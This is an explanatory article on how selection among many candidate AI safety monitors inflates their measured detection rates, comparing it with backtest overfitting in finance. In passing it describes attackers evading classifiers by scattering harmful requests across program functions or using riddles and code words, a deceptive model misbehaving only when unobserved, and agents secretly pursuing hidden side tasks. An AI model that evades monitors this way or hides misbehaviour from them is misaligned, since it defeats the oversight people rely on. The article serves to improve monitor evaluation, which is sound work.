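# Backtest overfitting and multiple testing when developing AI safety monitors

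## Safety monitors, backtests and choosing the best of many

A safety monitor is a classifier that flags harmful or deceptive inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system. Companies that run large language models use monitors to catch users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks, and increasingly to catch misbehaviour by the models themselves. Developers usually try many designs, score them all on the same labelled examples and keep the one with the best score. That score is partly luck, because picking the top scorer favours designs that happen to suit those examples.

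Quantitative finance ran into this problem earlier. Analysts looking for a trading strategy test many rules on past market prices, and the rule with the best record may owe it to chance. They call this backtest overfitting. It is a form of multiple testing, where the more hypotheses a researcher tests on the same data, the more likely it is that at least one looks true by accident. Finance has statistics that correct a winning strategy's record for the number of rules tested. The best known are the deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting. No published study appears to have applied either to safety monitors, so developers would have to adapt them first.

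### Kinds of monitor

A monitor scores a transcript, which may be a user's request, a model's reply or the log of an agent's actions. If the score exceeds a threshold the developer set, the monitor flags the transcript. The system can then block the reply or send the case to a stronger monitor or a person.

The monitors that take the least compute to run are probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, as it reads text). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The developers run labelled prompts through the model, save the activations from one middle layer and fit a logistic regression or a small neural network that predicts the label. Since the model computes its activations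 anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that a probe takes roughly six orders of magnitude less compute than running a separate language model as the monitor.

A prompted language model needs no training. The developer writes an instruction asking a general-purpose model whether a transcript is harmful. But Kramár and colleagues point out that using a model as capable as the monitored one to check every interaction could double the cost of the service. Fine-tuned classifiers, which sit in between, are language models, usually smaller ones, trained further on labelled examples until they classify reliably. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared all three kinds at Anthropic on requests for help with biological weapons. Their better linear probes performed about as well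 as a fine-tuned classifier 2% of the size of the model it guarded.

Companies often chain these monitors together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent as successive layers of the company's internal monitoring for misbehaviour by the models. The probes in Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) also detect misbehaviour by a model, in this case cheating on the task that earns its reward.

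Every kind of monitor leaves the developer with many choices. A prompt can be worded in any number of ways. A probe can read any layer and combine its scores for individual words in several ways, and its training starts from a random seed. Five layers, four ways of combining scores and five seeds already make 100 probes. A candidate is one complete combination of model, prompt or probe, seed, settings and threshold.

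### Error rates and AUROC

Suppose a developer runs a monitor on 200 harmful and 10,000 harmless transcripts and counts the results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. (Machine-learning papers call it the true positive rate, or recall.) The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.

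Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so neither figure means much without the other. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes two ready-made detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of harmless inputs but caught none of the plainly harmful requests.

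To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

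AUROC gives weight to thresholds nobody would use. For example, a monitor that ranks 90% of harmful transcripts above every harmless one and the other 10% below them all has an AUROC of 0.90. So does a monitor that ranks every harmful transcript above 90% of the harmless ones and below the other 10%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first monitor detects 90% of the harmful transcripts and the second detects none.

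Operators care about that low end because harmful cases are rare. If 100 transcripts in a million are harmful, the monitor in the table catches 80 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged transcripts is harmful. Companies choose their thresholds accordingly. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic calibrated classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of live traffic during a month-long trial. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

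Performance at such low false positive rates is hard to measure. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers*, Cunningham and colleagues reject the ordinary AUROC as unreliable there and find the detection rate at any single false positive rate too noisy. They instead use the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced logarithmically to give the low end more weight.

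Much of the noise comes from a shortage of harmful examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) studies probes for a future in which developers have thousands of records of good behaviour but only a few of misalignment, either because training has made bad behaviour rare or because a deceptive model misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it. Its main results use no validation set for tuning, because a developer in that position could not spare the examples. The table has a milder version of the same imbalance. The 10,000 harmless transcripts give the false positive rate a standard error of at most 0.1 percentage points, but the 200 harmful ones leave a standard error of 2.8 points on the detection rate, so a search over many candidates is more likely to overfit to noise in the detection rate.

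### Backtests and the Sharpe ratio

A trading strategy is a rule for buying and selling, such as buying the shares that rose most over the past year, holding them for a month, and repeating. A backtest is a simulation of the strategy on past market data that shows what it would have earned.

The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's mean excess return divided by the standard deviation of that return. Excess return is what the strategy earned beyond a safe investment such as short-term government debt. A strategy that beats the safe investment by 1% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 4%, has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.25. Analysts usually quote the yearly figure, which is about 0.87 if the months are independent (0.25 times the square root of 12). Dividing by the standard deviation penalises erratic gains, which is useful because a few lucky months can produce a high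 average.

The Sharpe ratio is still an estimate from limited data. Over five years, the yearly ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about 0.45, so roughly one worthless strategy in six will show a ratio of 0.45 or better. The textbook section *The Dangers of Backtesting* describes how analysts make this worse by repeatedly changing a parameter and checking the backtest, until the test data have in effect become training data. It advises using backtests only to discard bad strategies, never to improve one. Few monitor teams could follow this advice, since most of their work is comparing and adjusting designs.

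Developing a monitor is closely parallel to developing a trading strategy. The monitor corresponds to the strategy, the labelled transcripts to the price history, and the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate to the Sharpe ratio. Deployment corresponds to live trading, where the monitor or strategy is applied to new data that were not used to choose it.

Testing a safety monitor differs from backtesting a trading strategy in a few ways. Prices are ordered in time, so an analyst who shuffles them before splitting the data lets information from later periods leak into the training set. Monitor data need not be ordered in time, so a team can usually split its transcripts at random, provided that it keeps related ones together. For one set of tests, Cunningham and colleagues used only exchanges from attackers whose work had never entered the training data. A monitor team can also pay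 for new test cases, whereas an analyst can't produce more market history.

A second difference is the starting assumption. A trading strategy may well have no merit, so finance researchers test whether its true Sharpe ratio is above zero. Most monitors perform better than chance, so it is more useful to test whether a new monitor beats the old one, and by how much.

Correcting for luck in the selection of a monitor does not account for attackers' attempts to evade it. Rival traders can erode a profitable strategy by copying it, but people who want to misuse a model look for ways past its monitor. Attackers got around Anthropic's earlier classifiers by scattering a harmful request across the functions of a computer program, or by having the model answer in riddles and code words.

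### One hundred equal candidates

A made-up case shows how large the luck can be. A team knows from long use that its old monitor detects 80% of harmful transcripts. The team builds 100 candidate replacements and sets each one's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on a separate collection of harmless transcripts. It then scores all 100 candidates on the same 200 harmful transcripts. These 200 are the selection set, the labelled data the team uses to compare candidates and choose the winner.

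Suppose the work has achieved nothing, and every candidate's true detection rate is also 80%. A candidate then catches 160 of the 200 transcripts on average, with a standard deviation of between five and six. A single candidate picked in advance would catch 174 or more only about once in 150 tries. But the team tested 100 candidates. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one catches 174 or more is close to 50%, and the best one scores about 87% on average.

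The team would then report that it had cut the miss rate by about a third, from 20% to 13%. In deployment, the new monitor would still miss 20%. The seven-point gap is the inflation, which is the winner's score on the selection set minus its true score on fresh data from the same source. Swapping one 80% monitor for another is harmless in itself, but it becomes harmful if the team believes the 87% score and, say, drops a second layer of review.

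de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, analyse this situation in general, with any number of models scored on one shared validation set. When the models are equally good, the inflation of the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Four times as many harmful transcripts, 800 in all, would halve the team's inflation to about three and a half points. A clear leader reduces it too, because noise then has less chance to decide who wins.

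The example is therefore close to the worst case in two respects, because its candidates are all equally good and their errors are independent. Real candidates tend to miss the same difficult transcripts, so there are fewer independent chances for one to score well by luck. How much their errors overlap depends on the mix of candidates. On jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two fine-tuned classifiers agreed more closely than those of a probe and a classifier.

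Kramár and colleagues ran a search of this size for each of their probe designs, training it from 100 random seeds and keeping the seed with the lowest validation error. On separate test data, the chosen probe's error was typically only 0.003 lower than the median seed's. Architecture mattered far more. The median seed's test error ranged from 0.064 for a simple linear probe to 0.025 for the best design. So seeds of one design are fairly close to the 100 equal candidates, but differences between designs can be mostly real.

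### Selection inflation and ordinary overfitting

Ordinary overfitting happens inside a single model. Training fits the model's parameters to the training data, including its quirks, and the model does worse on new data as a result. The standard remedy is to score the model on data it never trained on.

The 100 candidates have already had that remedy, since none of them trained on the 200 harmful transcripts. Each candidate's score, taken alone, is an unbiased estimate of its detection rate. The bias enters when the team picks the highest score. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) describes this effect in statistical models generally and calls it "selection induced bias". Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and scores it on the rest, does not remove the bias either. According to *Understanding predictive information criteria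 for Bayesian models* (2013), the remaining bias is small when a researcher compares a few models but can be serious when there are very many.

A team that picks the best of many monitors can check for ordinary overfitting, find none, and still report an inflated score. The finance term "backtest overfitting" can be confusing here because it covers errors from choosing among strategies as well as from fitting any one of them too closely.

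The simplest protection is a sealed test set, labelled data that has not influenced any choice during development. If the team scored its chosen monitor once on 200 fresh harmful transcripts from the same source, the expected score would be 80%, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points.

Keeping a test set out of development takes discipline, even for small decisions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers and chose the weight given to each by minimising attackers' success on the test set. The test set was therefore no longer held out for those combinations. The effect was probably slight, since the choice involved a single number and equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair. They also tested the final system against about 198,000 new attack attempts.

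## How much backtests overstated returns in finance

To study inflated backtests, finance researchers have calculated how good the best of many worthless strategies should look. They have also followed real strategies and found that returns fell by about a quarter to about three quarters once the backtest ended. It is harder to establish how much of each fall comes from selection.

### Minimum backtest length

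Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, did the calculation for an analyst who tries N independent strategies, all with a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Over y years of data, each strategy's measured yearly ratio varies around zero with a standard error of 1/√y. The best of the N has, on average, a ratio of about b(N)/√y, where

b(N) = 0.423 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN)).

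Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, and e is about 2.718. The term b(N) is how much luck raises the best strategy's ratio, in standard errors. The minimum backtest length is the number of years of data needed to keep the average ratio of the best worthless strategy from exceeding a chosen level. If that level is 1, the length in years is b(N) squared.

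With 45 configurations, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 2.01 and 2.40, and their weighted sum is 2.24. Five years of data give the Sharpe ratio a standard error of 0.447. Multiplying 2.24 by 0.447 gives 1.00, which is the average backtested Sharpe ratio of the best of 45 worthless strategies.

| Independent configurations tried | Luck of the best, in standard errors | Years needed to hold it to a Sharpe ratio of 1 |
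|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 |

Bailey and colleagues write that an analyst with five years of data who tries more than 45 configurations is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1. That is too strong, because their formula gives the average highest ratio, and the chance of reaching 1 with 45 configurations is about 44%. But 45 is still far too high as a safety limit, since an analyst who wanted to keep the chance below 5% could try only four.

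In the same paper, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that ignored the search gave a probability of under 1% that the true ratio was below zero, even though the prices were random.

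If the 8,800 rules had been independent, the formula would predict a best ratio of about 1.9. The actual best was 1.27, lower because many of the rules made nearly the same trades. The best of 100 independent rules would reach roughly 1.27 over four years, so the effective number of trials on this one random series was somewhere around 100. The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would produce as much inflation as the correlated trials actually run. It is also an input to the deflated Sharpe ratio, which later built on the same formula.

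In these simulations, the strategy with the best backtest later returned zero, so an investor would have broken even on average. When Bailey and colleagues instead made each strategy's cumulative gains drift back towards a long-run level, the strategies with the best backtests went on to lose money, because the drift reversed their lucky gains from the first half of the data.

### Backtests compared with later returns

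Real strategies may have some merit, so an investor can't use the formula alone to judge how much of a given backtest to believe. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, examined 888 algorithms that users had written on Quantopian, a website for designing and backtesting trading strategies. Each algorithm had at least six months of data from after its backtest. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the Sharpe ratio over that later period.

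That figure is weak evidence of selection because six months is very short. A yearly Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, so even a backtest free of selection bias would predict it badly. The paper also found that the more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short. This is better evidence of selection, since noise in the later period would not grow with the number of backtests. However, users may have run more backtests on weaker ideas, which would produce some of the same pattern.

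Backtests also overstated the performance of professional products. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, studied 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and sold. Alternative beta strategies follow fixed rules, such as holding shares that look cheap by some measure. The Sharpe ratio fell by a median of 73% between the backtest and live trading. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives the median ratios as 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 in live trading.

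Selection could account for this whole gap. The backtests averaged 10.7 years, so the standard error of each ratio is about 0.31. The drop of 0.89 is about 2.9 standard errors, which is roughly how much luck would be expected to inflate the best result among 300 independent, equally good versions. A computer can easily search that many, but the study doesn't include a count of how many versions the banks tried.

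MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), a summary by researchers who helped to develop the deflated Sharpe ratio, reports that only 18 of the 215 strategies did better live than in the backtest, and 65 had a negative live Sharpe ratio. Some of those 65 may still have had a positive true ratio, because with an average of 4.6 years of live data, a strategy whose true ratio was 0.31 would show a negative one about a quarter of the time. The most complex strategies lost 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest, as expected from overfitting, since a complex strategy has more settings to tune. Suhonen and colleagues also tested whether the 2008–2009 crash explained the losses by comparing only the three years before and after each launch, and the median fall was still 62%.

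*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026), a newer and much larger study, gives more weight to market conditions. It followed 1,726 strategies from ten institutions between 2009 and 2025. Adjusted to the same volatility, their returns averaged 4.1% in the year before launch and 1.0% in the year after, a fall of about three quarters. Liu then compared each strategy with the average of others of its type, such as momentum strategies, which buy assets that have recently risen. Beating these peers in a backtest hardly predicted beating them in live trading. Most of the strong backtest performance came from the whole type doing well before launch. Returns fell over four percentage points more for strategies launched after the best conditions for their type than for those launched after the worst.

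Liu's results don't rule out selection. Banks decide which strategies to launch and when, and they may prefer types that have recently performed well. The sample also leaves out every strategy that a bank tested but never sold. Liu's comparison uses only the last year before launch, whereas Suhonen and colleagues used whole backtests, so the two studies may be measuring different things. Trading costs can't explain Liu's gap, because the returns before and after launch both exclude them.

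McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, came closest to separating the causes. They rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 academic studies. A predictor is a company characteristic, such as size or recent share price growth, that is related to the company's later returns. For each predictor, they simulated buying the fifth of shares it favoured most and betting against the fifth it favoured least. They then compared the returns during the years the original study covered, between the end of those years and publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

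Selection should inflate a predictor's returns only in the original study's sample, and investors can trade those returns away only once they know of the study. Average monthly returns were 0.582% in that sample, 0.402% between its end and publication, and 0.264% after publication. In a regression that compares each predictor with its own record in the original sample, returns were 26% lower before publication and 58% lower after it. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on statistical bias, because some investors see a study before it is published, and they attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to publication. The post-publication decline remained after controlling for the general fall in such returns over time. Later returns were also lower for predictors that were cheap to trade on, as one would expect if investors were exploiting them.

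The split is only approximate. In McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, the decline before publication was about 10% and not statistically different from zero. In the final version, returns held up for the first twelve months after the original sample ended and fell only later. A decline caused purely by luck in the original sample should appear immediately.

Academic predictors lost at most a quarter of their returns to bias, while bank strategies lost three quarters of their Sharpe ratio. One reason may be that the original academic samples were longer. They averaged 27 years, so a Sharpe ratio measured on them has about two thirds of the standard error of one from a bank's backtest. Another reason may be that academic predictors tend to be simpler. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* likewise links a published predictor's later decline to the number of operations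 needed to calculate it. In that analysis, the year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in decline. Practitioners often ignore such distinctions and halve every backtested Sharpe ratio. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) criticises this habit because it can penalise the strongest strategies too heavily.

### The dispute over published predictors

Academics have published hundreds of predictors of returns, and they disagree about how many are real. The usual test is the t-ratio, the average return divided by its standard error. For a trading strategy, this is roughly the yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. By convention, a t-ratio above 2 counts as significant. A worthless predictor has a t-ratio above 2 or below -2 about 5% of the time.

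Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argued that a new predictor should need a t-ratio above 3 because researchers had already searched through so many. They concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are "likely false". One of their tests was the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of tests to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among them. Of 296 published factors (their word for predictors and related variables), 158 failed this test.

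Hou, Xue and Zhang seemed to reach a similar conclusion in *Replicating Anomalies* (2017), where they reported that 286 of 447 predictors failed once they reduced the influence of very small companies.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) found in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* that most predictors could be replicated and also worked in new data covering 93 countries. Their replication rate was 82%. Alpha Architect's *Factors are global respectable and repeatable* contrasts this with 35% in more pessimistic studies.

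Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, argued that even the pessimists' own results support this view. In *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, Chen (2021) simulated the model that Harvey and colleagues had fitted and found that only about 9% of predictors with a t-ratio above 2 had a true return of zero. Harvey and colleagues had counted a predictor as false if it failed their stricter Bonferroni test. But that test is designed to avoid even one false positive in the whole set, so many real predictors fail it because the evidence for them isn't strong enough.

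Chen is right that the threshold depends heavily on how many errors a researcher will accept, and this removes much of the apparent conflict. In the model Harvey and colleagues preferred, a t-ratio of 2.27 is enough to keep the expected share of false findings to 5%, while a limit of 1% requires about 2.95. The Bonferroni threshold is about 3.8.

The two sides also make different assumptions about the predictors researchers searched through. The Bonferroni correction ignores how well the other predictors did, so each extra test only makes the significance threshold stricter. Jensen and colleagues used a Bayesian model, which estimates how good a typical predictor is from the results for many of them. If many perform well, a new one becomes more believable.

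Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, give a simple version of this reasoning. Suppose the true values behind the t-ratios of all the ideas researchers try are spread around zero with standard deviation σ, and that measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of the true value behind a measured t-ratio is then

t × σ²/(1 + σ²).

When σ is 0, every high score is luck and the estimate is zero. When σ is 1, half of the measured value is luck. Chen and Zimmermann estimate σ at about 3, so a published t-ratio needs to be reduced by only a tenth. Their estimate is high because the published t-ratios are so large. Of the 207 predictors they rebuilt, 74 had a t-ratio above 4, and a researcher testing worthless ideas would need about 16,000 attempts to get a t-ratio that high.

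Correlation matters because a hundred copies of one lucky predictor are no more convincing than the original. Chen and Zimmermann found that most pairs of predictors had correlations close to zero, and their simple corrections rely on this. One of the methods Harvey and colleagues used allows for any pattern of correlation, but it is a much stricter test. With 296 predictors, it multiplies the estimated share of false findings by about six. Jensen and colleagues sorted their predictors into 13 themes and see many of the predictors as versions of the same few ideas, which leaves fewer separate discoveries but makes each theme better supported.

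The number of unpublished failed attempts is the hardest quantity to estimate. Harvey and colleagues modelled the missing results. Chen instead used a worst case of 29,000 strategies that a computer generated by combining accounting figures without any theory. A third of them had t-ratios beyond 2. If researchers do at least as well as this blind search, at most 5% divided by 33%, or about 15%, of their significant findings should be false. A refinement lowers this limit to 9%.

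That result depends on giving tiny companies as much weight as large ones. When Chen weighted companies by market value, the refined limit for ordinary returns rose to 41%, which still supports the claim that most are true, but by a small margin. A true predictor may also be useless to an investor, and Chen notes that published strategies have not been profitable in recent years after trading costs. Chen and Zimmermann add that research on stock predictors may be unusually reliable. Attempts to forecast the return of the whole stock market, for example, replicated poorly.

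### Which findings carry over to monitors

The minimum backtest length calculation should carry over to monitors with little change, because it needs only the number of candidates and a standard error, though nobody appears to have tested it on monitors. With a true detection rate of 80%, the standard error on n harmful transcripts is 0.4/√n. The best of 100 candidates would score about 2.53 standard errors too high on average, so limiting that inflation to two percentage points would require (2.53 × 0.4/0.02)², or about 2,560, harmful transcripts. This assumes equally good candidates with independent errors, so most real searches would need fewer.

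The argument about σ also applies here, with the average candidate in place of zero. If candidates' true detection rates differ by about as much as the standard error, half of the winner's lead over the average is luck. If they differ by three times as much, a tenth of the lead is luck. Judging by the Gemini probe results, random seeds of one design probably differ by about one standard error or less, and different architectures by closer to three. A team should therefore discount a winning seed much more heavily than a winning architecture, even if both lead by the same margin.

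As in Liu's comparison with peers, a team can also score the old monitor on the same transcripts as the new candidates. An unusually easy batch of attacks raises every candidate's score, just as good conditions for one type of strategy raised all its backtests. A team that compared its winner with the old monitor's long-run detection rate would mistake the easier attacks for a better monitor. Using the same transcripts removes most of this shared error, but picking the highest scorer still favors candidates that got lucky.

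The right discount depends on the particular search, so the percentages from finance shouldn't be applied to monitors. For example, a 73% fall in a Sharpe ratio doesn't mean that a monitor with an 87% detection rate will really detect 23%. The t-ratio threshold of 3 is also specific to finance, since Harvey and colleagues derived it from the history of searches for stock predictors.

The drop in returns that McLean and Pontiff attribute to publication requires investors competing for the same profit, and the reversals that Bailey and colleagues simulated require returns that depend on past returns. Neither condition applies to fresh transcripts drawn at random from the same source as those used to choose a monitor, so on average the chosen monitor's score on them falls only by the amount that selection had inflated it.

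## Recording every choice made while developing a monitor

Correcting for luck requires knowing how many candidates a team tried, and few teams could give that number. A trial is one scoring of one candidate on data that can influence which candidate the team chooses. In *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods*, López de Prado and Lewis (2018) write that finance researchers often hide their trials, underreport them or never track them, for reasons ranging from negligence to fraud. Monitor developers often have a more innocent reason for not recording trials, because many of the decisions that produce a new one don't feel like experiments at the time.

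### Choices that turn into trials

The table lists thirteen such choices, with the options that Kramár and colleagues considered or settled on for their Gemini probes.

| Choice | Options in the Gemini study |
|---|---|
| Layer | One, halfway through the model, for every probe |
| Architecture | Linear, attention and several new designs, plus about 2,500 from an automated search |
| Aggregation over tokens (words or parts of words) | The mean, the maximum, or the highest average over ten tokens in a row |
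| Seed | 100 per design |
| Prompt wording | Nine prompts for the language-model monitor |
| Judge model | Three versions of Gemini 2.5 |
| Threshold | One for a probe, two for a probe that passes uncertain cases to a language model |
| Training mix | With or without very long prompts |
| Labelling rule | A disguised attack counts only if an automated judge finds the model's reply harmful |
| Excluded examples | 1,711 of 2,147 long attack prompts, because they overlapped with the training data |
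| Error weights | A missed attack counted 1 at first and 5 later |
| Headline metric | A weighted error rate, or one with a hard limit on false positives |
| Test sets shown | Nine, from ordinary traffic to jailbreaks |

A few options for each choice can produce many possible results. Ten layers, four architectures and five seeds make 200 candidates, and two labelling rules and three sets of error weights bring the total to 1,200. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested every combination of options in an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to make estimates closer to a number one has just seen. Nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers made 2,430 versions. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse.

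The amount by which luck inflates the best candidate's score grows much more slowly than the number of candidates tried. By the formula for b(N), the best of 200 equally good, independent candidates scores about 2.8 standard errors too high on average, and the best of 1,200 about 3.3. Leaving a few seeds out of the record therefore has little effect on the estimated inflation, but leaving out whole kinds of choice matters more. A team that mentioned only the five seeds of its winning design would imply an inflation of about 1.2 standard errors.

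*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect of seeds alone on 2,047 benchmark datasets. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised the AUROC by 0.016 on average, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The second increase is 1.6 times the first, the same ratio the formula gives for pure luck. According to the study, the effect disappears at about 5,000 examples. That looks optimistic. If the inflation is 0.016 at the median dataset size of 1,900 examples and shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it would still be about 0.010 at 5,000.

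### Choices made after seeing results

A developer who runs only one analysis can still have had many chances of a good score. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that multiple comparisons arise whenever the details of an analysis depend on the data, because different data would have led the researcher to a different analysis. In *questions about too good to be true*, Gelman (2014) gives the example of rules for including or excluding cases. The details of such a rule can depend on the results even when the rule fits the researcher's original hypothesis.

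Suppose a monitor flags 160 of 200 harmful transcripts. The developer reads the 40 misses, decides that ten are too ambiguous to call harmful, and removes them. The detection rate rises from 80% to 84% (160 of 190). But if a quarter of the flagged transcripts are equally ambiguous, applying the same rule to them would remove 40 more and return the rate to 80% (120 of 150). Looking for ambiguity only among the misses biases the result, even though the developer tried only one monitor and may have had a good reason for each removal.

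In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) worded their monitor's question differently on two benchmarks, a choice that is harder to judge. They trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, then used them to catch AI agents secretly working on a task the user hadn't requested. After each action, they added a question to the transcript and compared a probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". They tested three questions. On SHADE-Arena, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. On BashArena, they asked about "a hidden side task", because less specific questions produced false positives in its long episodes.

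They explain this choice openly, and a more specific question may be a real improvement. But the question's wording matches how the benchmark works, and an operator may not know in advance what kind of misbehaviour to ask about. On BashArena, the probe scored 98.0% AUROC and the best text monitor scored 97.6%, a gap small enough for the choice of question to matter.

Choices about test data can have larger effects. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that some jailbreak studies used as few as 40 prompts, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers had picked them. When they tested one attack on one model themselves, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on reasonable choices of chat template, token filter and numerical precision. A team that generates attacks to test its monitor makes the same choices. If it changes them after seeing how many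 attacks the monitor catches, each change is another trial.

A team can avoid many of these trials by setting its rules early. Vaccaro allows for conditional rules, such as a plan to switch to harder test questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. A monitor team could likewise decide in advance that if two labellers disagree about a transcript, a third will choose the label without seeing the monitor's score.

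### How the Gemini team chose its probes

Kramár and colleagues describe their search in enough detail to trace most choices to the data used to make them. They shared no prompts between their training, validation and test sets. They also made the test sets differ in kind from the validation data, which served as their selection set. For example, the ordinary traffic was unrelated to coding in the validation set but was all coding in the test set. They fixed the layer, learning rate and length of training for all the main probes, which adds no trials unless someone picked those settings by comparing scores.

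For each design, they picked the seed with the lowest validation loss (the weighted error rate) and reported that seed's loss on the test sets. They didn't use the test sets to choose the seed, so the choice didn't bias the reported loss.

Picking the seed this way cut test loss by 0.008 on average compared with the median seed. The typical gain was 0.003, and the average was higher mostly because two erratic designs gained 0.031 and 0.023. For one design, the chosen seed did slightly worse than the median seed. Even the average gain is small compared with the differences between architectures.

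In the study's table of seed results, the seed with the lowest test loss beat the median seed by 0.021 on average, so picking seeds on the test data would have made the apparent gain almost three times as large. Some of the extra gain would be luck, but some may be real, because the test sets contain kinds of prompt that the validation set lacks, and certain seeds may handle them better. Kramár and colleagues suggest that developers might find those seeds by using a better mix of validation data.

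#### Comparing the best of 100 seeds

To compare two designs, they estimated how often one would beat the other if someone repeated the whole procedure of training 100 seeds and keeping the best. Retraining that many probes each time would take a lot of compute, so they used a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from an existing one. For each design, it works as follows.

1. Draw 100 seeds at random from the 100 already trained, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
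2. Keep the drawn seed with the lowest validation loss.
3. Record that seed's test loss.

Many repetitions give a distribution of test losses for each design. From two such distributions, they calculated how often one design would have a lower loss than the other.

The selected probe averages its scores over a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It beat both linear baselines in every comparison and the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of comparisons. But it beat the best design from the automated search only 51% of the time, and a version of itself with a different aggregation rule 48% of the time. Repeating the search would be about as likely to favour one of these designs as another, so the study could not determine which was best.

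The bootstrap has two weaknesses. The seed with the best validation loss is selected in 63% of draws, and one of the top three is selected in 95%, so each frequency depends mainly on the test losses of about three seeds per design. Kramár and colleagues smoothed the distribution of losses for the error bars in their charts to reduce this problem. The bootstrap also keeps the test data fixed, so it doesn't account for chance variation in which prompts the test sets contain. A frequency of 0.96, such as the automated design had against the attention probe, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

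#### The automated search

The largest search in the study used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, using the highest-scoring versions so far as examples. A single run started from an attention probe and generated and scored about 2,500 architectures. The final architecture had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the ordinary attention probe.

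Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the large early drop in validation error during the run came from favourable seeds, and the test error improved less than expected from the validation curve. They trained each program with several seeds to reduce the noise. They also recommend starting with small runs and tracking measures that the search isn't optimising. A team that adjusts its set-up after a small run should also log the candidates from that run.

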